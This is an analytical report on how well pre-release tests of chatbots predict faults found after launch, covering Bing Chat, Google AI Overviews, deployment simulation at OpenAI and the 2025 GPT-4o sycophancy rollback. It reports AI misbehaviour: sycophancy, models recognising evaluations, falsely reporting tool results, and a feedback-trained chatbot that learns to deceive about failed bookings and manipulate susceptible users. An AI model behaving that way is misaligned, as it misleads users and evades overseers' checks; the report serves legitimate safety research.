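Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked 1,955 people to judge both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, the experiment scored lower than the policy people liked less. Overall, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, while 37% ranked the experiment best. Aversion to experiments therefore seems real but far from universal.

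Meyer's reply works well for routine updates. If a company plans to give everyone a new version next week anyway, a small trial beforehand is an extra precaution. A rule that required consent for the trial but not for the launch would encourage the company to skip the trial. The education company Pearson drew criticism for testing whether encouraging messages in its software helped students. Students who got no messages attempted more problems than those who got them. Without the test, Pearson might well have given the messages to everybody.

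The reply is weaker for a new model with unknown faults, because it assumes that both options are unobjectionable. It also compares the test with imposing one of them on everyone, although a company could often recruit volunteers or wait instead. The company may also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

Meyer has shown that people are inconsistent in judging experiments more strictly than untested launches, but they could become consistent by demanding more of launches instead of less of experiments. Meyer and colleagues accept that it is often perfectly reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. Their findings are a good reason to hold untested launches to at least the standard people already apply to experiments.

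The four views disagree mainly about what tests can find before a release, what users' feedback shows after it, whether anyone can undo the harm, and who decides that a model is ready. The complaint about consent depends most on who decides. It would be weaker if the company no longer decided alone, but it would still have some force.

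## Can tests before release find what public use finds?

Defenders of early release argue that some faults are discovered only when the public uses a chatbot. If tests could find those faults first, companies would have much less reason to expose people to them. Whether tests can find a fault depends on how rare it is and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### The arithmetic of rare faults

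Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, and testers run n independent conversations. Each conversation is free of the fault with probability 1 − p, so all n are free of it with probability (1 − p)^n. The testers therefore see the fault at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault appears one time in a million, testers who try 10,000 prompts have about a 1% chance of seeing it. They would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance. If people have 100 million conversations a day with the released chatbot, the fault will appear about 100 times a day.

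The rule of thumb from drug trials also follows from the formula. If n tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate p that the testers can't rule out with 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n, p is very close to 3/n.

| Test prompts, with no failures | Highest rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 600,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
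| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 100 million | 0.000003% | 3 |

The true numbers could be far lower than the upper limits in the last column. But companies' tests mostly fall in the top half of the table. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, while released models handle billions of requests a day.

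Multiplying a failure rate by the number of conversations gives only a first approximation, according to *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), because it assumes that failures are independent. Real failures are often linked, because when one user posts a way to make a chatbot fail online, thousands of others may try it the same day.

Ordinary tests are still useful for common faults. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a clean result should change a tester's mind. A tester might be unsure whether a fault occurs in 1% of answers or 0.5%. If the model then passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only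 1.3. For a fault 100 times rarer still, it makes practically no difference.

Skilled red teams can learn more from each attempt. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a team can break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If this team tries once to break a model and fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to get as much evidence about a fault at the 0.1% level. But a team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often learns nothing from a failure, however high its success rate. Kaur works for a security company's research lab, which may have an interest in promoting better red teaming, but anyone can check the algebra.

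### Asking the same question again

Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. Most tests use each prompt only once or a few times.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small models that anyone can download with 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. With one answer per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Large commercial models may well do better, but a single safe answer from one of them is equally weak evidence that it will answer the same request safely every time.

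Collecting 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computing, so the researchers also tried a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered a model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to write those answers. The estimated rate for the original is then one in 10,000. This method matched the estimates from collecting all 10,000 answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It requires access to the model's internals, which developers have but most outsiders don't.

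Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, took the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolated the trend to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A company could use even such rough forecasts to learn that a fault its tests had never produced was likely to appear after release.

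Both methods reduce the number of tests a company needs, but they help less if the test prompts don't resemble the ones people will send. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change a prompt's risk by several orders of magnitude.

### Long conversations with Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and began admitting people from a waiting list. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes the preparations. The company had started examining the underlying model, GPT-4, in late summer 2022, and red-teamed it with OpenAI, with no extra safeguards on the model. Experts then attacked the Bing features in numerous rounds. Other testers looked for ordinary shortcomings without trying to provoke anything.

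Some early users still got hostile replies. After Marvin von Hagen tweeted the chatbot's internal rules, it told him they were "more important than not harming you", in an exchange quoted by Stratechery.

After a week of public use, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that chats of 15 or more questions could become repetitive or depart from the intended tone. It thought long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft said it had to build the product with the public because "this can't be done solely in the lab". The thumbs-up rate for answers was 71%, so the average rating would not have revealed the problem.

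Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per chat and 50 per day. In another post, *The new Bing & Edge*, it said that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Many users wanted longer chats back, and within days Microsoft raised the limits to six per chat and 60 per day. *The new Bing and Edge*, the post announcing the increase, said that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate chats, and that finding them was "the very reason" for testing in the open. By September the limit per chat had reached 30 exchanges, and a Microsoft executive quoted by OnMSFT said that hardly anyone hit it.

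The fault's rarity doesn't excuse Microsoft for missing it before release. If 1% of chats are that long, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Testers could also have deliberately kept talking. Microsoft apparently didn't know that people would want to talk to a search engine for two hours, and it admitted that it hadn't fully envisioned people using the chatbot for social entertainment. It learned from public use how long to make its tests, which is useful, but it didn't need to launch in 169 countries to find that out.

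A much smaller trial had already produced a warning. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared, a user in India complained on a forum that a Bing chatbot was misbehaving. Willison, in *Notes from Bing Chat*, described the trial as a secret preview. One forum post is easy to overlook, but it suggests that a few outside users could find the chatbot's bad behaviour months before its launch.

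### A question nobody had asked Google

In May 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. These are summaries that a language model writes for Google's search page, using information from top-ranked websites. Google's *AI Overviews* says the company had red-teamed the feature, tried it on samples of typical searches, and tested it on a share of live search traffic. After the release, people began sharing absurd answers, and Google said there was "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature".

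One of the absurd answers was to the question "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had asked Google before screenshots of the answer spread. There was little serious writing on the subject, and the overview relied on a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished. Other overviews drew on forum jokes, such as a suggestion to use glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy.

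A sample of typical searches is a poor way to find this kind of fault. Google's testers could hardly have guessed the question about rocks, because each strange question is extremely rare. But there are so many of them that people ask some all the time.

A red team might still have tested for these categories of problem before launch, although the categories are easier to name in hindsight. Search engineers already used the term "data void" for a subject with few good sources, nonsense questions are easy to think of, and satire is easy to find online. Google also made its repairs by category. Its more than a dozen changes included better detection of nonsensical questions and less use of satire and forum posts.

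Google reported that AI Overviews broke its content policies, for example with harmful or obscene answers, in fewer than one in seven million unique searches that produced an overview. To support that figure by testing, Google would have needed to check about 21 million answers and find no violations. The figure is also weak evidence of how often overviews were merely wrong. Google kept the feature and expanded it, as Engadget's *1.5 billion people see Google's AI Overviews each month* later reported.

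### When the tested model isn't the product

Researchers usually test chatbots through an API because it lets them send prompts automatically. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add its own instructions, filters and other features, so the same underlying model can give different answers there.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues measured this difference in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* for conversations in which a user seems to be losing touch with reality. They chose 14 opening messages about subjects such as conspiracy theories, signs of mania and half-formed scientific ideas. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user for 20 exchanges. The researchers ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on ChatGPT's website and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. On the website, research assistants had to copy the messages by hand.

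Two assistants graded each reply for four kinds of bad behaviour, including flattery and reinforcing delusions, and four kinds of good behaviour, including disagreement and suggestions to seek help. They gave more points for stronger examples. GPT-4o averaged 12.7 points of bad behaviour through the API but 7.4 on the website, where it also suggested outside help 40 times as often. GPT-5 averaged about 2.0 through the API and 2.3 on the website, a difference that could be due to chance.

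Both methods correctly showed that GPT-5 behaved better than GPT-4o. But bad behaviour fell more than sixfold in the API results and only about threefold on the website, so a company that relied on the API results would have overestimated its progress.

A test of two or three exchanges would also have been misleading, because it would have found little difference between the two models. On the website, they reinforced delusions and raised the emotional tone to a similar degree in the first few exchanges, but diverged sharply in the second half of the conversations.

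The researchers also compared their API results from October 2025 with tests run in August by Sam Paech, who created the original set of conversations. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October the balance had reversed, although the model's name in the API was the same. OpenAI's documentation says this name points to whatever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT currently uses, so a test result can become outdated without any announcement.

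The exact scores are uncertain because each combination had only 14 conversations, the user was simulated, and the graders agreed only moderately. But the gap for GPT-4o is probably too large to be an accident. A developer can close such gaps by testing the complete product, including its website and filters, before launch, but outsiders can't do that until the company gives them access.

### Models that recognise a test

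A realistic-looking conversation may still contain clues that it is a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 included work by the UK's AI Security Institute on this problem. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor, but mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who look only for such remarks would therefore greatly underestimate how often a model can tell it is being tested.

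Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warned that a deceptive model might behave differently when it recognises a test, though recognising a test doesn't prove that a model does so. More prompts won't solve this, because if a model is more careful whenever it recognises a test, 10,000 answers with no problems mostly show that it behaves well in tests.

### Replaying real conversations

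Deployment simulation uses real conversations instead of invented prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it at OpenAI. The method has five steps:

1. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with a released model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a setting that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
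3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each known kind and count how often it occurs. The resulting rates are their forecast.
5. If the company releases the model, the researchers grade real conversations with it in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). All came from users whose settings allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The sample left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to those.

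The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden content or sensitive conversations, such as helping with violent crime or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task, but also included signs that the model was treating the conversation as a test. A version of GPT-5 graded the replies.

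For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. These later predictions were the main forecasts, and OpenAI didn't have them when it decided to release the model. The forecasts for earlier models were entirely retrospective.

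### How accurate the forecasts were

For a release decision, it helps to know whether a fault will become more or less common. The researchers compared their method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. Among the 13 faults whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in either direction, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%), against seven (54%) for the difficult prompts. The advantage is large, but the sample is small. With smaller changes included, the simulation was correct for 20 of 27 faults, against 16 for the difficult prompts.

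The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a method can get a high correlation just by putting faults in roughly the right order, because some faults are always much more common than others. For example, GPT-5.4 invented facts in about 322 of every 100,000 replies and gave unsafe help with self-harm in fewer than four.

Some forecasts were very accurate. GPT-5.2 had misreported what its tools did, or invented their results, in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted that this rate would rise to 198 for GPT-5.4, and it rose to 207. A company that had such a forecast before launch could fix the problem or at least knowingly accept it.

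Over all 20 categories, however, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 categories, but its average error, by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, was slightly larger. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where rates really changed, but in only three of the nine where they stayed about the same. But a company doesn't know beforehand which group a fault belongs to.

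The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The previous model's rate was 11, so assuming no change would have been off by only a factor of about three. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real product. They estimated that simulating the product's setting perfectly would have reduced the largest error to about 2.5-fold, and said they had since fixed what they suspected was the main cause.

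The comparison with difficult prompts is also less certain than it appears from the headline figures. The forecasts from before the release were somewhat more accurate on average than estimates based on those prompts, but chance alone would produce such an advantage about 13% of the time. In the final version, the result narrowly reached the usual standard of statistical significance, but by then the researchers had corrected errors in their analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they said this result should not count as confirmation.

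Calculator hacking also provided the only test of whether the method can find new faults. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed afterwards that their audit would have found it before release. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one fairly common fault, which the researchers already knew existed.

### Does a replay look like a test?

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and judge whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were obvious clues. In some of the real conversations it mislabelled, users were informally testing the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

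The researchers also examined the model's written reasoning. In tests of whether it would deceive people or cheat, the model explicitly reasoned that it was in an evaluation in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the type of test, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how somebody might be overseeing it in 62% to 76% of those tests and 0.12% of real conversations.

For replayed conversations, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of the figures for real use. Replays therefore seem much harder to recognise than conventional tests. But two of the measures depend on the model writing down what it suspects, and the Claude Opus 4.6 figures suggest that models often don't.

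Replays are harder when a model can take actions such as editing files or sending messages. These actions could cause real damage during the simulation, so another model has to invent plausible results for them. The researchers tried this with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A judge model compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator was also given the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past results and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, about what random guessing would produce.

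### Public conversations as a substitute

Only the developer has access to users' recent conversations with its chatbot. To see whether outsiders could use the method, Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users had given explicit permission to publish their anonymised conversations in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

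The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. On average, the predicted rates were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Outside auditors usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for dishonest behaviour and similar faults rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this increase could have been due to chance.

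These forecasts are too weak to justify a release on their own, but an auditor could use them to check whether a company's figures are plausible. WildChat also shows that volunteers who know what they are agreeing to can provide a useful collection of conversations. Those conversations were with ChatGPT's underlying models, though, so they may be a poorer guide to other companies' chatbots.

### What a replay leaves out

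Deployment simulation weakens the case for learning from each new release. Once a company has a large stock of conversations, it can replay them to look for many common faults in the next version without exposing anyone to them. It can't do this for its first chatbot. In February 2023 Microsoft had little to replay beyond conversations from its quiet preview, and a new company would have to begin with public data or a small trial. Google had old searches to replay, but they would not have included a question that almost nobody had asked.

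Tests before release also miss very rare faults. Williams and colleagues gave the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, which a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including. Even their audit of some 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about one in 35,000 replies. At 100 million replies a day, a fault just below that limit would occur nearly 3,000 times a day. Importance sampling might help with faults that somebody has thought to look for.

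The method also generates only one new reply per conversation. In a long replayed chat, the old model wrote all the earlier answers, so the test can't show how the new model's own answers would affect its later ones. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several exchanges in early experiments. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed most in the later parts of the delusional conversations, so generating only one reply could matter for some faults. The forecast for encouraging emotional dependence, which might well build up gradually, was 10.6 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 32.1.

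New abilities cause a more basic problem, because people don't ask an old model to do things it can't do. A million conversations with a chatbot that only answers questions will contain few realistic tests for one that can manage a bank account or work alone for days. Developers can write new tests for such abilities, but they must again guess how people will use them. They still need some real use to correct those guesses, though it can come from a small group before public release, as it did with OpenAI's long-running model.

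## Does users' approval show that a model is ready?

When people use a new version of a chatbot, in a small trial or after a full release, the company has to infer how well it works from evidence such as ratings, choices between answers, return visits, conversations and complaints. Most of these show whether people like the chatbot. To judge whether it is ready, the company also has to consider faults that people like or never notice.

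### What each signal measures

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost a company almost nothing to collect, but few people leave them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, mark about 0.1% of replies with a heart. The hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often leave them on the last message of a pleasant chat. Users seldom reward a refusal, even a correct one. Ratings also miss some faults that show up later. Someone who loses money by following a chatbot's tax advice may not find out for a year, and is then unlikely to go back and rate the reply.

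ChatGPT also shows some users two replies and asks which they prefer. It did this millions of times a day, according to passages from *The Wall Street Journal* quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Asking directly reaches people who would never rate a reply unprompted, and because they compare two replies, it doesn't matter how generously they rate. But users may choose the friendlier reply over the more accurate one, especially if they can't check the facts. The same article said that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals hardly improved on OpenAI's internal tests of abilities such as science and reasoning.

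Data on return visits covers all users, including those who never rate anything. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People may also come back because they are lonely or can't stop. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It found that the people with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average those who used ChatGPT most. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since unhappy people may use chatbots more, but a company can't assume that more use means more benefit.

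Ratings and return visits are also poor checks on each other. At Meta, users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week. A chatbot that keeps people coming back by flattering them could do well on both measures.

Companies can use another model to sort conversations in bulk by subject or problem. This can reveal harm that nobody reports, but only if somebody looks for it. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. After releasing GPT-5 that August, the company examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which would be about 560,000 people.

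In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated reader to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what somebody did after the chat.

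Complaints on social media can alert a company to a problem it had no category for, but they come from an unusual group of people. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) examined 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about chatbots and found that negative posts about particular models were nearly twice as common as positive ones (38% against 20%). For OpenAI, the negative share rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, while ChatGPT grew to about 800 million weekly users. The mood on Reddit is therefore a poor guide to how most users feel.

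Loud complaints can also push a company in the wrong direction. Platformer reported a large backlash from users when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Psychiatrists who compared the two models found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. In February 2026, when OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o permanently, a small group of users again begged the company to keep it. In a post about love quoted by Fortune (2026), one wrote that only GPT-4o "made me feel it". These people were describing a real loss, but their protests are weak evidence of whether the model was safe for them.

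People who believe a chatbot's mistakes don't complain about them, and may count as satisfied users. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a person who had been "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed and only later blamed ChatGPT's sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of the first signs of trouble at OpenAI was a flood of emails praising ChatGPT. Sam Altman and other leaders received them in March 2025 from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

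OpenAI was then working on another update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions and narrowed them down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees told the newspaper that, in an A/B test, users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily when they used it.

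The update included more recent data, changes to the chatbot's memory, and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote afterwards that each change had looked beneficial by itself. Its early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that an honest reply scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on predicted user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and predicted approval for the rest, the honest reply wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the main reward counts for only 60%, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8 with the same scores, and training starts to make flattery more common.

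OpenAI's fixed tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged the behaviour. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The people who tested the model by hand liked it less. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in over-the-top language, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The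 two accounts may describe the same worry in different words, but by either account, the company knew before the launch that some of its experts had doubts.

OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called the decision "the wrong call". It began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when Altman announced that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality". Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model in every conversation, to reduce the flattery while engineers prepared the rollback. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

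Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collected several explanations that staff gave in public. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed unintended effects of the system message that came with the update. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said the company had not built enough nuance into its use of feedback. Both explanations are compatible with the company's later analysis, since a bad system message can worsen a tendency that training has already strengthened.

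OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the rollback, said that people were now using a version with "more balanced behavior". This was GG, a version from late March. But Altman had written that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to the *Times*, GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG therefore became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and GPT-5, which was less validating, didn't arrive until August. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The complaints that weekend had correctly identified the problem, but they compared HH with the chatbot people were used to, which was already quite flattering.

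### Why the A/B test missed it

An A/B test can detect small changes in rare events if enough people take part. Suppose the old version gives a seriously harmful response to 0.05% of users during a test and the new one to 0.1%. These rates are invented for illustration. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the two versions are equally harmful. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of users it needs in each group is roughly:

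n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Each group would need about 47,000 people, of whom the old version would harm about 24 and the new one about 47. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so the two groups together would have been about 0.02% of them. Meta's tests of its chatbot were larger, with at least a million prompts for each version, and detected a rise in hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies.

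OpenAI's test was therefore probably large enough, but it did not measure the harm. It compared ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and none of these would have revealed the extra 23 people in the example. Suppose 2% of users press thumbs-down, which is about 940 people in each group. The two groups would differ by more than 40 about a third of the time by chance, so 23 extra complaints could not be told apart from chance variation. The harmed users also might not complain. If they enjoyed the conversation and pressed thumbs-up, they would slightly raise the new version's rating.

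A company could instead have an automated grader look for harmful replies in both groups and have people check the ones it flags. The grader wouldn't need to be perfect. If it found every real case but wrongly flagged 0.5% of the other users, the company would need about 360,000 users in each group, which is many more but still easy for OpenAI to get.

Even a small test could detect a rise in flattery itself. If flattering replies rose from 10% to 15%, again as an invented example, graders would need only about 700 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Harms that develop slowly are harder to detect, because a test that lasts a few days can't show how months of daily flattery affect a person. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

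The disagreement between the testers and the A/B results was useful information. The testers judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, while the A/B tests measured which replies users liked. The much larger number of users made the measurement of their preferences more precise, but it didn't help OpenAI determine whether the model behaved as intended.

### The promises OpenAI made

OpenAI published two lists of promised changes, one straight after the rollback and the other on 2 May. By late 2026 it had clearly made some of them, but others are hard to check from outside the company.

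| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Kept. The system card for GPT-5 reported sycophancy scores |
| Let bad behaviour, including personality problems, block a launch even if the metrics look good | Partly visible. OpenAI halted a model in September 2026 after it failed safety tests, but has announced no launch stopped over personality |
| Give testers' impressions more weight | Outsiders can't tell |
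| Add an opt-in "alpha" phase in some cases | No clear example for a new personality |
| Improve tests and A/B experiments | Kept for tests, with deployment simulation. Little is public about the A/B experiments |
| Give long-term satisfaction heavy weight in feedback | Doubtful |
| Let users choose between personalities | Kept. Users of newer models can pick a style such as "friendly" and adjust its warmth, as Fortune reported |
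| Announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations | Outsiders can't tell, because they wouldn't know about unannounced updates |

The promise about long-term satisfaction matters most, because it concerns the incentive that caused the problem. In December 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, in an article reposted by Low (2025), that Altman had directed staff to use user signals more, including one-click feedback. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of doing so and could now benefit from the increase in daily users. Some employees had earlier warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, according to the passages that ziyunli quoted. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had circulated a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

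Returning to the same signals within eight months is hard to reconcile with the promise, although OpenAI had better tests by then and would be more likely to notice if flattery increased again. Neither report states how much weight the signals had in training, and a company can want more users while still caring whether they are satisfied a year later.

Later measurements are mildly reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) had a language model grade how much chatbots flattered people and agreed with them across 30 tasks. With ordinary instructions, the chatbots were sycophantic on average, but newer models were not substantially worse than older ones.

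Letting users choose a personality addresses complaints that ChatGPT has become too cold or too gushing. It does less for people who are harmed by flattery, since they may well choose a flattering personality.

### Models that learn whom to manipulate

Before the GPT-4o update, researchers had shown what training on user approval could do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a small chatbot based on Meta's Llama 3 talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the approved ones, and repeated the process until approval stopped rising.

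The experiments covered four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent, and approved if it supported them. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. In the third, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and in the fourth they asked political questions. The original chatbot behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, except for some of its advice about harmful activities. After a few rounds of training, it encouraged drug use, said that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of harmful activities and agreed with extreme political views.

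At first every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, and gave the chatbot a short description of each user that hinted at whether they were gullible or independent. The chatbot learned to encourage the susceptible users' harmful plans while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The result still held when the descriptions didn't say who was gullible.

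Encouraging only the 2% earns the chatbot the most approval, because most users would mark it down if it encouraged them, while the 2% would approve less if it didn't. It could gain up to two percentage points of approval this way without annoying anyone else, so it would look slightly better than an honest model in an A/B test.

Standard tests were little help in detecting the bad behaviour because they didn't include the cues that triggered it. Training often left the chatbot's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, its scores didn't differ from the original chatbot's.

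Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores but otherwise didn't help much, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about its failures and learned to talk people out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

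The experiment's main weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers chose situations in which harmful replies would earn approval, so the results can't show how often this happens in practice. They argued that the danger exists if even a small share of real users reward harmful replies, which seems plausible. They also found similar effects in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, still far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

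Meta has since trained a model on feedback from real users. Han and colleagues built a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, and gave it different weights alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Then they compared three versions in a live A/B test:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
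| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

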